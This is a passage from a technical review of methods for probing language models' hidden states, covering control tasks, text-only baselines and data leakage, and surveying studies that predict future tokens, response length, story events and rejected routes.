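The more common method scores the state and the text separately and subtracts, which can hide what the state adds to the text. Suppose a model is about to answer A, B, C or D, all equally likely. A text reader can predict only whether the answer will be in the first pair (A or B) or the second (C or D), and a probe of the state can predict only whether it will be the first member of its pair (A or C) or the second (B or D). Each scores 1 bit, so subtracting gives zero. Together they identify the answer and score 2 bits, so the state adds 1 bit beyond the text.

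Hewitt and colleagues found a milder version of this in ELMo, an older network with two contextual layers on top of plain word vectors. When they subtracted the word vectors' score, part-of-speech information fell from 0.20 bits in the first contextual layer to 0.16 in the second. When they gave the word vectors to both probes, it fell only from 0.22 to 0.20. About half of the apparent decline was in information the word vectors already supplied.

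A reader without limits would gain nothing from the state, so a positive value depends on the reader's limits as much as on the model. A better reader will usually get a smaller value.

The joint probe can also do worse than the text-only probe when data is limited, because it has thousands more inputs, even though in theory it could ignore them. In *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (2026), some combined probes compressed the states and a few text features together and scored exactly the same as probes on the states alone, probably because the compression lost the text features. A safer design starts from the text reader's prediction and trains the probe only to correct it.

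*Confidence Without Cause* (2026) tested whether hidden states help predict a model's sensitivity to shortcuts in physics problems when combined with other signals. Adding them to a predictor that already used the other signals raised AUROC from 0.705 to 0.772. With only 135 groups of problems, the 95% interval for the gain was −0.001 to 0.137, which includes zero, so the result doesn't establish that hidden states improve the prediction.

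### Changing the units of the outcome

Ustaomeroglu and colleagues object that rescaling the outcome can change usable information. Their example is Y = X + noise, where X and the noise are independent Gaussian variables with variance 1. The mutual information between X and Y is 0.35 nats. In one family of predictors that Xu and colleagues analyze, the predicted mean of Y is a linear function of X and the predicted variance is fixed. Usable information in this family is the variance of Y times R², the fraction of that variance that the best linear prediction explains. In the example, it is 2 × 1/2 = 1 nat. Multiplying Y by ten raises it to 100 nats but leaves the mutual information at 0.35 nats.

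The objection is correct for this family because its variance is fixed. If the predictors could also fit their variance, rescaling would add the same amount to both losses, and the difference would stay at 0.35 nats. A discrete outcome has no scale to change, because a probe gives an answer the same probability whether its label is 1, 10 or "A". The researcher's choice of categories still affects the score, but it can also affect the mutual information, as when lengths are sorted into sixteen ranges instead of eight.

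In Ustaomeroglu and colleagues' second example, which concerns probes in general, Y₁ is always 0, while Y₂ equals X half the time and 0 otherwise. A probe that sees X predicts Y₁ perfectly and makes errors on Y₂, even though only Y₂ shares any information with X. They let X be uniform between 0 and 10 and put the shared information at half of log₂ 10, or 1.66 bits. For a continuous X it would be infinite, because Y₂ gives the exact value of X half the time. The figure is correct if X instead takes ten nonzero values with equal probability, such as the whole numbers from 1 to 10. If 0 were one of the ten values, a Y₂ of 0 could also mean that X is 0, and the shared information would be 1.52 bits.

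The corrected example is a good reason not to compare raw losses between outcomes, but subtracting each loss from the outcome's entropy solves the problem. For Y₁, both are zero, so the difference is zero. For Y₂, the entropy is 2.66 bits and the best probe's loss is 1 bit, which gives the correct difference of 1.66 bits.

### Control tasks

A probe with enough capacity and training data might learn a task by itself, using the state only to identify the current word. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, measured this capacity with random labels. Their real task was to tag each word in English sentences with one of 45 parts of speech. For the control task, they gave each distinct word a random tag, with common tags more likely, and used that tag wherever the word appeared. Grammatical knowledge doesn't help with random tags, so a probe can succeed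 only by recognizing each word and memorizing its tag. It can only guess the tags of words absent from its training data, which limits its score.

Selectivity is the accuracy on the real task minus the accuracy on the control task. These are the results for ELMo's first contextual layer, in percentage points:

| Probe | Real tags | Random tags | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
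| One hidden layer of 1,000 units | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
| One hidden layer of 10 units | 97.2 | 80.6 | 16.6 |

The larger probe scored 0.1 points higher on the real task and more than 21 points higher on the random one, so its small advantage on the real task may come from memorizing words. Dropout, a popular way to limit probes by randomly switching off units during training, did not reliably raise selectivity, but shrinking the hidden layer did.

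Selectivity also changed the comparison between layers. A linear probe was more accurate on the first contextual layer than on the second (97.2% versus 96.6%) but less selective (26.0 versus 31.4). Hewitt and Liang suggest that the probe may score higher on the first layer only because it can identify the word more easily there.

The design works only when the same items appear in both the training and test data, as words do. A proper test set shares no prompts with the training set, so if each prompt had a random label, every probe would score at chance on the test set, and selectivity would just be accuracy minus chance. A more useful control for future outcomes assigns a random outcome to each possible current token. It measures how well a probe can identify the current token and memorize its assigned outcome.

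### Control functions and the argument about memorization

Pimentel and colleagues reject the distinction between reading a property from the state and learning the task. If the aim is to estimate mutual information, a probe that learns the task better gives a better estimate. They also observe that the ideal solver of a control task is a lookup table of word tags, which needs no trained parameters. Choosing probes for high selectivity therefore favors those that memorize poorly, although memorizing words is part of knowing a language.

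They propose to change the input and leave the labels alone. A control function c throws away part of the state, and the gain is the information lost:

gain = I(T; R) − I(T; c(R)) = I(T; R | c(R)),

where R is the representation and T the tag. The second equality holds because R determines c(R). In their experiments, c replaced BERT's vector for a word in its sentence with a fixed vector for the word alone. English tags had 3.61 bits of entropy. A probe left 0.39 bits of uncertainty using the fixed vectors and 0.23 using BERT's, for a gain of 0.16 bits. The estimated gain was positive in only five of eleven languages, even though the true gain can't be negative.

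Zhu and Rudzicz (2020), in *An information theoretic view on selecting linguistic probes*, argue that the two controls are equivalent. Unlike Pimentel and colleagues, they defend the distinction between an informative representation and a probe that has learned the task well, since either can produce a low loss. They show that if selectivity uses losses instead of accuracies, its error as an estimate of mutual information is the difference between two divergences, one for the real task and one for the control. The error in the estimated gain has the same form. With perfect randomization, selectivity and gain differ only by terms that don't affect the choice of probe.

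The proof assumes that the control labels are independent of the representation and that the control function's output is independent of the real labels. Neither assumption holds for the original methods. Hewitt and Liang's random tag depends only on the word, and the representation identifies the word, so the tag and the representation share as much information as they can. Pimentel and colleagues' fixed word vectors remove most of the uncertainty about the real tag. If both controls were noise, they would add almost nothing to the outcome's entropy minus the loss.

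The experimental support is also weak. Zhu and Rudzicz ranked more than 10,000 probe configurations by selectivity and by gain. They describe the two rankings as highly correlated, but the rank correlations were 0.16 in English, 0.09 in French and 0.14 in Spanish, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation. They note that the accuracy and loss versions of the same criterion correlated no better with each other, but this suggests that all the rankings were noisy.

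### When selectivity gives the wrong ranking

*Probing via Prompting* (Li, Cotterell and Sachan, 2022) reports a case in which two common controls give completely conflicting results. The paper compares ordinary probes of GPT-2 with a method that adds a trainable sequence of vectors before the text and has the frozen model produce the label. It tests each method on real and random part-of-speech tags, using both the trained network and a copy with random weights.

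| Method | Real tags, trained network | Real tags, random weights | Random tags, trained network | Random tags, random weights | Selectivity, trained network |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 94.3 | 13.1 | 74.5 | 7.7 | 19.8 |
| Probe with hidden layers | 94.0 | 47.9 | 69.6 | 45.7 | 24.4 |
| Linear probe | 89.6 | 38.8 | 48.8 | 35.8 | 40.8 |

With random weights, prompting barely beat always choosing the most common tag, which scores 12.6%. By this test, prompting learns the least by itself of the three methods, but it also has the lowest selectivity, which would make it the least trustworthy.

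The random-tag scores on the two networks explain the conflict. Prompting scored 74.5% on the trained network and 7.7% on the other, but the two scores would be about the same if they depended only on the method's own capacity. The trained network helps with the control task, presumably because it makes words easy to recognize and can store associations in response to the added vectors. A control task therefore measures the method and the representation together, so comparing selectivity across very different methods can rank them wrongly.

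### Counting the cost of learning

Voita and Titov (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, measure how much data a probe needs as well as how well it finally performs. They imagine that Alice and Bob both have the hidden states, but only Alice has the labels, and she wants to send them in as few bits as possible. Under the online code, she sends the first block with a uniform code, which costs log₂ K bits per label if there are K possible labels. Both then train the same probe on that block, and Alice uses its probabilities to encode the next one. They retrain on everything sent so far and continue:

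total length = t₁ log₂ K − Σᵢ log₂ pᵢ(labels in block i + 1 | their states),

where t₁ is the size of the first block and pᵢ is the probe trained on the first i blocks.

The next table applies the formula to 8,000 answers with four options each, for two invented sets of states.

| Block | Probe's training data | Loss, states 1 | Bits, states 1 | Loss, states 2 | Bits, states 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
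| First 500 | None | 2.0 | 1,000 | 2.0 | 1,000 |
| Next 500 | 500 | 1.2 | 600 | 2.0 | 1,000 |
| Next 1,000 | 1,000 | 1.1 | 1,100 | 1.8 | 1,800 |
| Next 2,000 | 2,000 | 1.0 | 2,000 | 1.5 | 3,000 |
| Last 4,000 | 4,000 | 1.0 | 4,000 | 1.0 | 4,000 |
| **Total** | | | **8,700** | | **10,800** |

A uniform code would need 16,000 bits. Both probes finish with a loss of 1 bit, so comparing their final losses would show no difference. The code is shorter for the first set of states because its probe learned most of the pattern from 500 examples.

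Voita and Titov applied this to the tagging experiment. On ELMo's plain word vectors, a probe with two hidden layers scored 93.7% on the real tags and 96.3% on the random ones, so judging by accuracy, the random tags were better represented. The online code was 173 kilobits long for the real tags and 302 for the random ones. The probe could predict the random tags easily only after it had memorized thousands of separate associations. Unlike accuracy, the code lengths also led to the same conclusions across ten probe designs.

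Description length is a good measure of how easily a probe can learn to predict an outcome from a state, but it understates how much information the state holds about that outcome. In the example, the first code saves about 0.91 bits per answer over the uniform code, while the final probe saves 1 bit. A short code also doesn't show where the information came from, since an obvious clue in the prompt would shorten the code too.

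### Baselines for future outcomes

All of this work on controls concerned grammar, where the main worry was that a probe would memorize words. When a probe predicts future outcomes, there is a greater risk that the prefix already reveals the outcome.

| Baseline | What a higher probe score rules out | What could still explain the score |
|---|---|---|
| Base rates | Always predicting the most common outcome | Any pattern linking the prefix to the outcome |
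| Shuffled labels | A procedure that scores above chance on noise | Clues in the text, or near-copies in the test set |
| A random label for each current token | Memorized associations with that token, if the score is much higher | Clues elsewhere in the text |
| Untrained network | Clues just as readable in any scrambled copy of the text | Training that made ordinary clues easier to read |
| Earlier layers | Information just as readable before the later layers | Later layers' better reading of the prompt |
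| Current token | Local pairings, such as "New" before "York" | Clues earlier in the text |
| Text-only predictor | Clues that this predictor can find | Clues that need a better reader |
| Second language model | Conclusions that the other model also reaches from the prefix | A difference in skill between the models |

Random labels can't detect the main confound, because they disconnect the outcome from the text as well as from the state. Suppose half of all prompts contain the word "briefly", and a model gives short answers to those prompts and long answers to the rest. A probe can predict the length perfectly, scoring 1 bit, just by detecting "briefly" in the state. If a researcher shuffles the lengths among the prompts, a probe trained on them will score at chance on new prompts. Assigning a random label to each current token would also give a low score, so selectivity would be high.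 The probe would pass both controls even though it had detected only a word in the prompt. A text-only predictor would also score 1 bit, so the conditional usable information would be zero.

*The Model's Tell* (2026) ran a shuffled-label control on probes that predict whether a model will leak confidential text from its context. With shuffled labels, the reported AUROCs for system prompt leaks were between 0.500 and 0.523. This is good evidence that the probes' real scores did not come from memorizing individual samples, but the control would have given the same result even if certain words in the attack had revealed the outcome.

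When the baseline is an untrained network, the probe's target must still be the trained model's output. The baseline's score also depends on which weights are randomized. Li and colleagues randomized every weight in GPT-2, and the accuracy of their probe with hidden layers dropped from 94.0% to 47.9% on parts of speech. Voita and Titov kept ELMo's trained word vectors and randomized only the layers above them, and accuracy dropped from 97.8% to 95.7%. The networks and probes also differed, but the second baseline is clearly stricter because its probe can still use what the network learned about individual words during training.

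Text-only predictors range from a bag of words, which counts words and ignores their order, to a language model trained for the purpose. Even the simplest can be hard for a probe to beat. *PRISM* (2026) reexamined a published probe that detected a model's awareness of being tested. The probe was 95.1% accurate, but a bag of words on the same sentences reached 96.5%, mainly by using words such as "test" and "hypothetical". In *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?* (2026), ten features of the visible text matched or beat hidden-state probes in the usual setting, where the model writes an answer.

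A weak text baseline can greatly inflate the state's apparent contribution. In *Operational Proto-Introspection*, probes predicted whether an answer would be correct from its first 48 tokens, before any result appeared. Their AUROC was 0.758, which was 0.243 higher than that of a baseline using a few surface features, but only about 0.118 higher than that of a classifier using all the words, with more weight on the distinctive ones. A stronger text baseline might have narrowed the gap further.

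A second language model is probably the strictest of these baselines. *Masked by Consensus* (2026) trains a probe to predict one model's correctness from another model's hidden states on the same question. The paper distinguishes public information, which any model could get from the question, from privileged information about the first model's own processing. The same design works for future outcomes if both models read the same prefix and the target is always what the first model goes on to write. If the probes on both models score equally well, that suggests the outcome could be inferred from the text. The first model may still have had a plan, which the second predicted correctly. If the second model is much weaker, the probe on the first may score higher simply because the first model understands the text better.

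### Splitting the data by prompt

These comparisons are all unreliable if the training and test sets share prompts. Suppose a researcher samples 50 continuations from each of 100 prompts and splits the 5,000 rows at random. Nearly every prompt will then appear in both sets. If the model gives its usual answer to each prompt 95% of the time, a probe can score about 95% by memorizing those answers. All continuations, token positions and paraphrases of a prompt therefore belong in the same set, and the text-only baseline needs the same split, as in *Beneath the Surface of Chains-of-Thought* (2026).

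The probe that *PRISM* reexamined had overlapping training and test data. Of the 685 positive test examples, 194 also appeared word for word in the training set, and 676 of all 1,370 test examples had a closely matched partner there. The bag-of-words baseline did about as well after the auditors removed both kinds of overlap, so leakage did not explain the baseline's success. Leakage could still have inflated the probe's score.

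Leakage can also lower a score. *Decomposition-Induced Context-Memory Conflict* (2026) used pairs of questions with nearly identical text and opposite labels. When a random split separated the pairs, a probe at layer 8 tended to give each test question its training partner's label, so it was right only 24.4% of the time, well below chance. Keeping each pair on the same side of the split raised its accuracy to 56%.

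One way to test for leakage is to train the probe on random labels, with every row from the same prompt sharing one label. If the probe beats chance on the test set, it must be recognizing prompts from training. Shuffling labels row by row won't reveal this leakage, because near-identical rows from the same prompt then get unrelated labels.

The layer should be chosen on different data from the data used to report the probe's score. With 200 test prompts and a balanced yes-or-no outcome, the accuracy of a useless probe varies around 50% with a standard deviation of 3.5 points. If 32 layers each had such a probe and their scores were independent, the highest score would average about 57%. *Why2Speak* avoids this inflation with nested cross-validation, which selects the layer using only the training data in each round.

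Error bars should also treat the prompt as the independent unit. With 100 prompts of 50 rows each, treating all 5,000 rows as independent gives a standard error of about 0.7 points for an accuracy near 50%. If all 50 rows from a prompt tend to be right or wrong together, the true standard error is close to 5 points. Resampling whole prompts, with all their rows, gives an interval that accounts for this correlation.

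## Probes trained to predict later tokens, events and response properties

Researchers have trained probes to predict many kinds of later output, from the token after next to the length of a whole answer. Most of these probes beat chance. Few of the studies also test a predictor that uses only the text, and in those that do, that predictor achieves much of the same gain over chance.

### Tokens after the next one

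In 2023, Pal and colleagues tested how well the second, third and fourth upcoming tokens can be predicted from a single hidden state of GPT-J. They compared four methods. Two were linear maps from the hidden state, one predicting the later token directly and the other predicting the final-layer state that would produce it. The other two copied the hidden state into a run of GPT-J on an unrelated prompt to test whether the model would continue as it had in the original text. One used a fixed phrase as the prompt, and the other used ten vectors trained to make the model produce the later tokens.

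The table gives the percentage of 1,000 test positions at which each method's top choice matched GPT-J's own output, at the method's best layer.

| Method | Second token | Third token | Fourth token |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear map to the token | 27.5 | 19.4 | 14.7 |
| Linear map to the final state | 29.2 | 19.0 | 15.8 |
| Copied state, fixed prompt | 20.8 | 30.0 | 36.5 |
| Copied state, trained prompt | 48.4 | 43.7 | 46.9 |

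The best-known result is a score of 48.4%. The only outside baseline, a bigram model that predicts from the frequencies of token pairs, scored 20.1% on the second token.

Accuracy in the fixed-prompt row unexpectedly rises with distance, probably because both copying methods also receive the tokens in between. To predict "City" from the state at "Madison Square Garden is located in", the new run gets the copied state followed by "New York". A language model given "New York" will often write "City" without any copied state. The missing control is a run with the same intervening tokens but no copied state. The linear maps receive only the hidden state, so they are cleaner evidence. Their accuracy falls with distance, and the better one beats the bigram model by about nine points on the second token.

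Two other details suggest these figures are higher than they would be on typical text. Pal and colleagues tested only positions where GPT-J had predicted the next token correctly, which favors predictable passages. The trained prompt's accuracy on the second token also rose with GPT-J's confidence in the first, from 26% when that confidence was below 30% to 95% when it was above 90%. The method worked best on states from the middle layers, whereas the immediate next token was easiest to read at the last layer. A probe of the last layer alone could therefore miss some information about later tokens.

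### Tokens and answers in written reasoning

In *How Far Ahead Do LLMs Plan?*, Xu, Yu and colleagues (2026) looked for the same kind of information in chain-of-thought reasoning, the text a model writes before its answer. (A different team defined usable information.) Their probe passes a hidden state through a small trained network, then through the model's own output layer. They applied it to Qwen3-32B and to a 7-billion-parameter model they trained with reinforcement learning on the study's 12 tasks. The smaller model's reasoning was more decisive and about a tenth as long as Qwen3-32B's, so they treat its results as an upper limit on planning for these tasks.

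For the smaller model, the true token was among the probe's top five guesses more than half the time, but only for the next two tokens. The probe predicted further ahead on tasks whose reasoning follows a regular pattern, such as Parity, where the model goes through a string of digits and decides whether a given digit appears an even or odd number of times. Qwen3-32B's later tokens were much harder to predict, especially on the regular tasks. Neither result has a text-only baseline, which matters because a reader who had seen the model count 20 digits could also guess how it would count the next one.

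Parity is more informative when the probe has to predict the final answer. The prompt contains all the digits, so it determines the correct answer before the reasoning starts. But when the model had counted all but the last digit, the probe gave the answer a probability of only 0.51, compared with 0.5 for guessing. Once the model had counted the last digit, the probability was 0.97 for the smaller model and 0.94 for Qwen3-32B.

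A state that held only the running count would produce this pattern. In Xu and colleagues' printed example, 18 of the 41 digits match the digit being counted. At that rate, the running count with one digit left would equal the final answer only about 56% of the time. The probe therefore found no sign that the model had accounted for even the next digit, although that digit was already in the prompt.

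On questions that depend on knowledge or common sense, the probe could often predict the answer from the first few tokens of the reasoning. Xu and colleagues call this a vague gist rather than a plan, because the early predictions were less accurate than the answers Qwen3-32B gave when it had to respond without reasoning. That comparison may understate what the early states encode, because a direct answer uses every layer of the model, while the probe applies a small network to the state of only one layer.

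The early signal was still useful. When the probe was confident within the first five tokens, the researchers stopped the reasoning and had Qwen3-32B answer directly. This cut the reasoning short on 16.2% of the common-sense questions and none of the Parity problems, and lowered accuracy by an average of 0.03 points across all tasks.

### Numbers in a list

In *Large Language Models Can Take False First Steps at Inference-time Planning*, Yan, Zhu and Sanborn (2026) suggest that a model's foresight grows as it writes. They asked Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen-2.5-7B to list random guesses of people's heights. Each model produced 69 lists of 60 numbers, each list starting from a different height. For each distance between the current position and a later number, they fitted a linear regression from the hidden state to that number and recorded the fraction of variation explained (R²).

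R² fell steeply as the distance grew. But when Yan and colleagues held the distance at eight tokens, which is the third number ahead, R² rose over the course of the list, to nearly 0.8 for Llama and close to 1 for Qwen. Their explanation is that a human prompt leaves the model uncertain which continuation fits, so its early plans soon change, and that the plans become stable as the model's own output fills the context.

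There are simpler explanations. The researchers used greedy decoding, so the starting number determines the whole list. If the lists fall into a repeating pattern, as greedy output often does, a reader could predict the third number ahead from the text alone. A regression on the last few numbers in the list would test this, but the paper doesn't report one.

The regressions may also have fitted noise. Each used about 4,000 inputs and only 69 examples, and the paper describes no held-out data. The researchers used a penalty that limits overfitting but kept its size fixed. A fixed penalty has less effect when the numbers are more spread out, so R² could rise along the list simply because the lists diverge.

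A second experiment, which used no probes, compared human-supplied and self-generated context. Llama's first number averaged −1.9 when it continued 64 random numbers drawn from a distribution with a mean of 10, and 9.4 when it continued 64 numbers of its own. This supports the claim that a model behaves differently on its own text, but it doesn't show how much of the later list the hidden state encodes.

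### Properties of a whole response

A model may determine general properties of its response without determining the exact words. Dong, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Emergent Response Planning in LLMs*, trained probes on the model's state at the end of the prompt, before it wrote anything. They tested four instruction-tuned models of 7 to 8 billion parameters and their base versions. The probes predicted six outcomes: the response's length, the number of steps in a math solution, the animal in a story, the answer to a multiple-choice question, whether an answer would be correct, and whether the model would judge a factual claim correctly.

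The probes predicted all six response properties better than chance. Predicted lengths and step counts correlated strongly with the actual values in the instruction-tuned models and less strongly in the base models. Within each model family, the probes did better on larger models. They also predicted length much better than the models did when asked to estimate it.

The paper defines response planning as any nontrivial prediction of this kind. By that definition, a model that always counts in twos would count as planning its tenth number. The only baseline for the four classification outcomes was random guessing, so the probes may have relied on clues visible in the prompt. For example, a question about why oceans matter calls for a longer answer than a request for a capital city.

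Some of these outcomes also came early in the response. The story task asked for a single sentence introducing an animal, and in one example "parrot" appeared about ten words in. The multiple-choice task asked for one short sentence of explanation before the answer. Because the questions tested common sense, the model may already have computed the answer by the end of the prompt. This agrees with the early answers Xu and colleagues found on the same kind of question.

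Dong and colleagues also applied their probes, which they had trained at the end of the prompt, to later points in the response. Accuracy started high, dropped in the middle and recovered near the end. They suggest that the model first forms an overview, then concentrates on local wording, and finally returns to the global plan. But the information may have stayed in the state in a form that the probes were not trained to detect. Training a new probe for each position would separate the two explanations.

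### Output length, with a text baseline and a ceiling

Merzouk, Carpov and colleagues (2026), in *How Much is Left?*, studied length with better controls. They trained linear probes on three instruction-tuned models of 7 to 8 billion parameters and seven data sets. At the end of the prompt, the probe beat a constant guess in every combination of model and data set they ran. On the five natural-language data sets, its average error was 0.57 to 0.88 times that of always guessing the median length.

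For Llama-3.1-8B on GSM8K, a set of grade-school math problems, they also measured a text-only baseline and a ceiling. The baseline predicted answer length from the prompt's length and words, giving more weight to distinctive words. For the ceiling, they sampled ten new answers to each problem and predicted the length of each from the median length of the other nine. The last column shows how much of the possible improvement each predictor achieved.

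| Predictor | Average error (tokens) | Share of possible improvement |
|---|---|---|
| Median length for the data set | 58.7 | 0% |
| Prompt length and words | 50.5 | 34% |
| Probe at the end of the prompt | 42.3 | 69% |
| Other answers to the same prompt | 34.8 | 100% |

Surface features of the prompt were thus enough to get about half of the probe's advantage over a constant guess. A language model trained to estimate length from the text would presumably get more of it, since the number of steps in a math problem depends on what the words mean. The true minimum is also slightly below 34.8, because nine samples give only a rough estimate of the median.

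Two artificial data sets show that a linear probe can miss information that is certainly in the prompt. Each prompt asked the model to count up or down to a given number, so a person could read the exact response length from it. For Llama, the probe's average error was about 5 tokens when the model counted down, but about 30 when it counted up. The probe's error for Mistral when counting up was 135 tokens.

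The researchers trained a second probe to predict how many tokens remained at each point in the response. They compared it with a countdown, which takes the estimate made at the end of the prompt and subtracts one for each token written. The probe beat the countdown by more than a token in 13 of 20 combinations. States in the middle of a response therefore improve on the first estimate, but the text written by then might allow the same improvement, and the study has no text-only baseline for these positions. Probes trained on shuffled lengths did far worse, which rules out memorization but not the possibility that the probe relies on clues in the text.

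The same problem affects the paper's most striking result. When Qwen3-4B wrote "Wait" in the middle of a math solution, the predicted remaining length rose by an average of 73 tokens, compared with a drop of 0.7 at similar positions elsewhere. The model's state may encode the extra work ahead, but a text-only predictor could also learn that "Wait" usually precedes a long correction. Merzouk and colleagues acknowledge that their comparison can't distinguish between these explanations.

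They also report that adding the probe's direction to Llama's activations lengthened its answers and subtracting it shortened them. All of their results exclude the longest responses, those that reached the length limit.

### Events in a story

Jung, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Narrative Lookahead in LLMs*, measured distance in events instead of tokens. They prompted four models of 24 to 32 billion parameters with "Write a long story" and collected 500 stories from each. Another language model, GPT-6 Sol, marked 23,355 significant events in the 2,000 stories. It labeled each event as a change in a character's thoughts or feelings, in a relationship between characters, or in the outside world. An event could have more than one label.

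At the end of each event, linear probes predicted the labels of the next event and each one after it. For each model, the researchers trained the probes on 300 stories, chose the settings on another 100, and tested on the remaining 100. They scored the probes by average precision, which equals 1 if every event with a label ranks above every event without it. A predictor that gives all events the same score has an average precision equal to the fraction of events that have the label.

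For the text-only baselines, an embedding model turned the story so far into a vector, and linear probes made the same predictions from that vector. One main version embedded the whole text at once, and the other embedded one chunk per event and averaged the resulting vectors. Other baselines used only the last three sentences, or only the number of sentences and tokens so far. The table gives the scores for the next event, averaged over the three labels.

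| Model | Label frequency | Position in story | Last three sentences | Better main text baseline | Hidden-state probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-3.1-32B | 0.472 | 0.541 | 0.622 | 0.611 | 0.701 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 0.430 | 0.520 | 0.609 | 0.602 | 0.643 |
| Gemma-4-31B | 0.473 | 0.590 | 0.653 | 0.673 | 0.754 |
| Mistral-Small-3.2-24B | 0.466 | 0.513 | 0.590 | 0.575 | 0.656 |

The probe beat both main text baselines for all four models, by margins unlikely to be due to chance. But most of its advantage over label frequency could be obtained from the text. Position in the story alone accounts for a quarter to two fifths of that advantage, probably because stories tend to open and close with different kinds of events.

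The probe predicted events significantly better than label frequency for the next five events in OLMo, seven in Qwen, nine in Gemma and four in Mistral, with isolated successes further ahead in two of the models. It did significantly better than the text baselines only for the next event. Two events ahead, Gemma's probe scored 0.215 above label frequency but only 0.012 above the better text baseline. Five events ahead, Mistral's probe scored 0.057 below the better text baseline.

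The states may still add information about events after the next one, because a study with 100 test stories and a correction for 120 comparisons could have missed a small advantage. OLMo's probe beat the text baseline by 0.027 when predicting two events ahead, and the 95% interval only just included zero.

The advantage for the next event is also hard to interpret, because the embedding model's vectors are meant for general purposes such as search and classification, not for predicting how a story continues. A fairer baseline would be another language model that reads the same story, as in the cross-model design of *Masked by Consensus*. Jung and colleagues describe their result only as an advantage over these particular text predictors.

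The labels are reasonably reliable, at least for OLMo. A majority of three readers accepted 92% of the marked events in 30 of its stories. Their agreement with the labels, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, ranged from 0.63 for thoughts and feelings to 0.85 for the outside world. The study used a single short prompt, so other genres or more detailed instructions could give different horizons.

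To try to steer the stories, the researchers then took the direction that the probe used to predict relationship events and added it to one layer of OLMo, at the end of the prompt and at every token after that. At the second-highest strength, the share of relationship events rose by 17 percentage points. Subtracting the direction lowered the share by 24 points, and a random direction of the same size lowered it by 7. Adding the probe's direction also reduced the other two kinds of events, so the effect wasn't specific to relationships. At the highest strength, 7 of 100 stories contained no recognizable events.

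Steering failed in Gemma, even though Gemma had the highest probe scores. In a pilot with 30 stories per setting, weak steering had no clear effect. Stronger steering in either direction reduced relationship events, and at the two highest strengths every story broke down. The direction that best predicts an event evidently can't always be used to control it. Even the OLMo experiment doesn't show that the state at the end of one event determines what kind of event comes next, because the researchers pushed the model toward relationships throughout the story.

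### Options the model rejects

A model that compares two options might also represent the future of the one it rejects. Because that future never appears in the output, it is easy to mistake other information for it. Sion tested for this representation in Gemma-4-31B with small graphs. The prompt lists the rules for moving between labeled stops, and the model has to choose between two routes, A and B, that end in different rewards. Sion used a probe just before the answer to try to identify the second stop on the route the model was about to reject.

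Sion had already changed the probe's target once. The original target was the last stop on the rejected route, but in all 300 pilot graphs this stop had the smallest reward printed in the prompt, so a probe could have found it without any information about the route.

With the new target, the probe chose among six candidates and succeeded only if it was right for both graphs in a pair. Guessing independently for each graph would succeed 1/36 of the time (0.028). On 293 pairs, the probe scored 0.020. A baseline that used seven features of the text and the model's choice, without tracing any routes, scored 0.195.

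The probe's failure turned out to be weak evidence about Gemma. The probe matched Gemma's state with a candidate using a fixed vector for each label, regardless of where the label appeared in the prompt. With these vectors, it couldn't reliably identify even stops that the prompt named explicitly. Sion replaced them with Gemma's hidden states at each label's position in the prompt, and the score rose to 0.69 in the best configuration.

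A probe could achieve this success with information about the chosen route alone, because each graph has only two second stops, one on the chosen route and one on the rejected route. If the two stops are K and M and the chosen route goes through K, then M must be on the rejected route. Sion built a decoder that first identified the chosen stop and then named the other one. It scored 0.818, compared with 0.688 for the probe that decoded the rejected stop directly.

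Sion's matched-world design removes this shortcut by adding a fork to the rejected route. One branch leads to a reward and the other to a dead end of the same length. The paired graph swaps the two branches' roles but keeps the model's choice, the chosen route and the list of labels the same. Elimination therefore gives the same answer in both graphs and can be right in only one.

The hidden states at the labels could still reveal the answer, so Sion put the rules that differ between the two graphs after the labels. The states at the labels depend only on earlier text, so they are identical in both graphs. Any success above 50% then has to involve the state just before the answer.

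The design also required a different statistical test. Sion first planned to count the pairs in which the probe was right both times, with 25% as the chance level. But a probe that always gives opposite answers to the two graphs is right both times in half of all pairs, even if it has no information about the correct answers. In a simulation of such a probe, the original test gave a false positive every time. Sion therefore scored each graph separately against a chance level of 50%.

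The probe scored 52.1%, which is consistent with guessing. The same method identified the first stop on the chosen route among 12 candidates 88.6% of the time, so it could detect some facts about the graph. When the rules that differ came before the labels, the score for the rejected route rose to 70.3%. In that version, the hidden states at the labels could already reflect which branch led to the reward. Using those states alone gave only 44.5%, so the probe seems to have needed both them and the state before the answer.

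Gemma may not need the details of the rejected route by the time it answers. The correct choice depends only on which route has the larger reward, and simple probes could read the difference in rewards quite accurately. Ustaomeroglu and colleagues did find information about unused correct paths, but their codes summarized the model's states across the whole prompt, and clues next to the goal could have produced their result. Sion removed such clues and looked for one specific stop in one state.

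### How the baseline changes the horizon

The table compares how far ahead each study could predict with how well its probes did against the text.

| Study | Outcome | Reach of the probe | Comparison with text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pal and colleagues | Tokens | Fourth token, with low accuracy for linear maps | Beats token-pair frequencies on the second token |
| Xu and colleagues | Tokens in reasoning | Two tokens; more on regular tasks | Not tested |
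| Xu and colleagues | Final answer | From the start for some knowledge questions; last step for Parity | Not tested |
| Yan and colleagues | Numbers in a list | Third number ahead, late in the list | Not tested |
| Dong and colleagues | Six response properties | Whole response, sometimes one sentence | Not tested |
| Merzouk and colleagues | Length | Whole response | Twice the improvement of word features, in one test |
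| Jung and colleagues | Event types | Four to nine events | Better for the next event only |
| Sion | Rejected route | None detected after controls | Far worse in the first test |

The story study shows the effect of the baseline most clearly, because both comparisons use the same probes, stories and labels. The measured horizon is four to nine events, but it drops to one when the probes are compared with a baseline that reads the text. The long horizons in the other rows might also shrink, but finding out by how much would require running that baseline.

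A short horizon can be equally misleading, because the ceiling usually falls with distance too. Jung and colleagues sampled their stories with fairly high randomness and didn't estimate how predictable the later events were from the story so far. Their falling curves may therefore reflect the unpredictability of the stories as much as what the models encode. In the parity task, by contrast, the correct answer was fully determined from the start, so the flat curve shows that the probed states lacked a readable answer.

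Some apparent disagreements arise because studies predict different outcomes. Dong and colleagues conclude that models plan much of a response in advance, while Xu and colleagues call them short-sighted. A common-sense answer that the model can recall immediately is a different target from a count it has to build up digit by digit. A coarse property can also be predictable when the words aren't. For example, a model asked for a recipe will almost certainly list ingredients, even if its tenth word could be almost anything.

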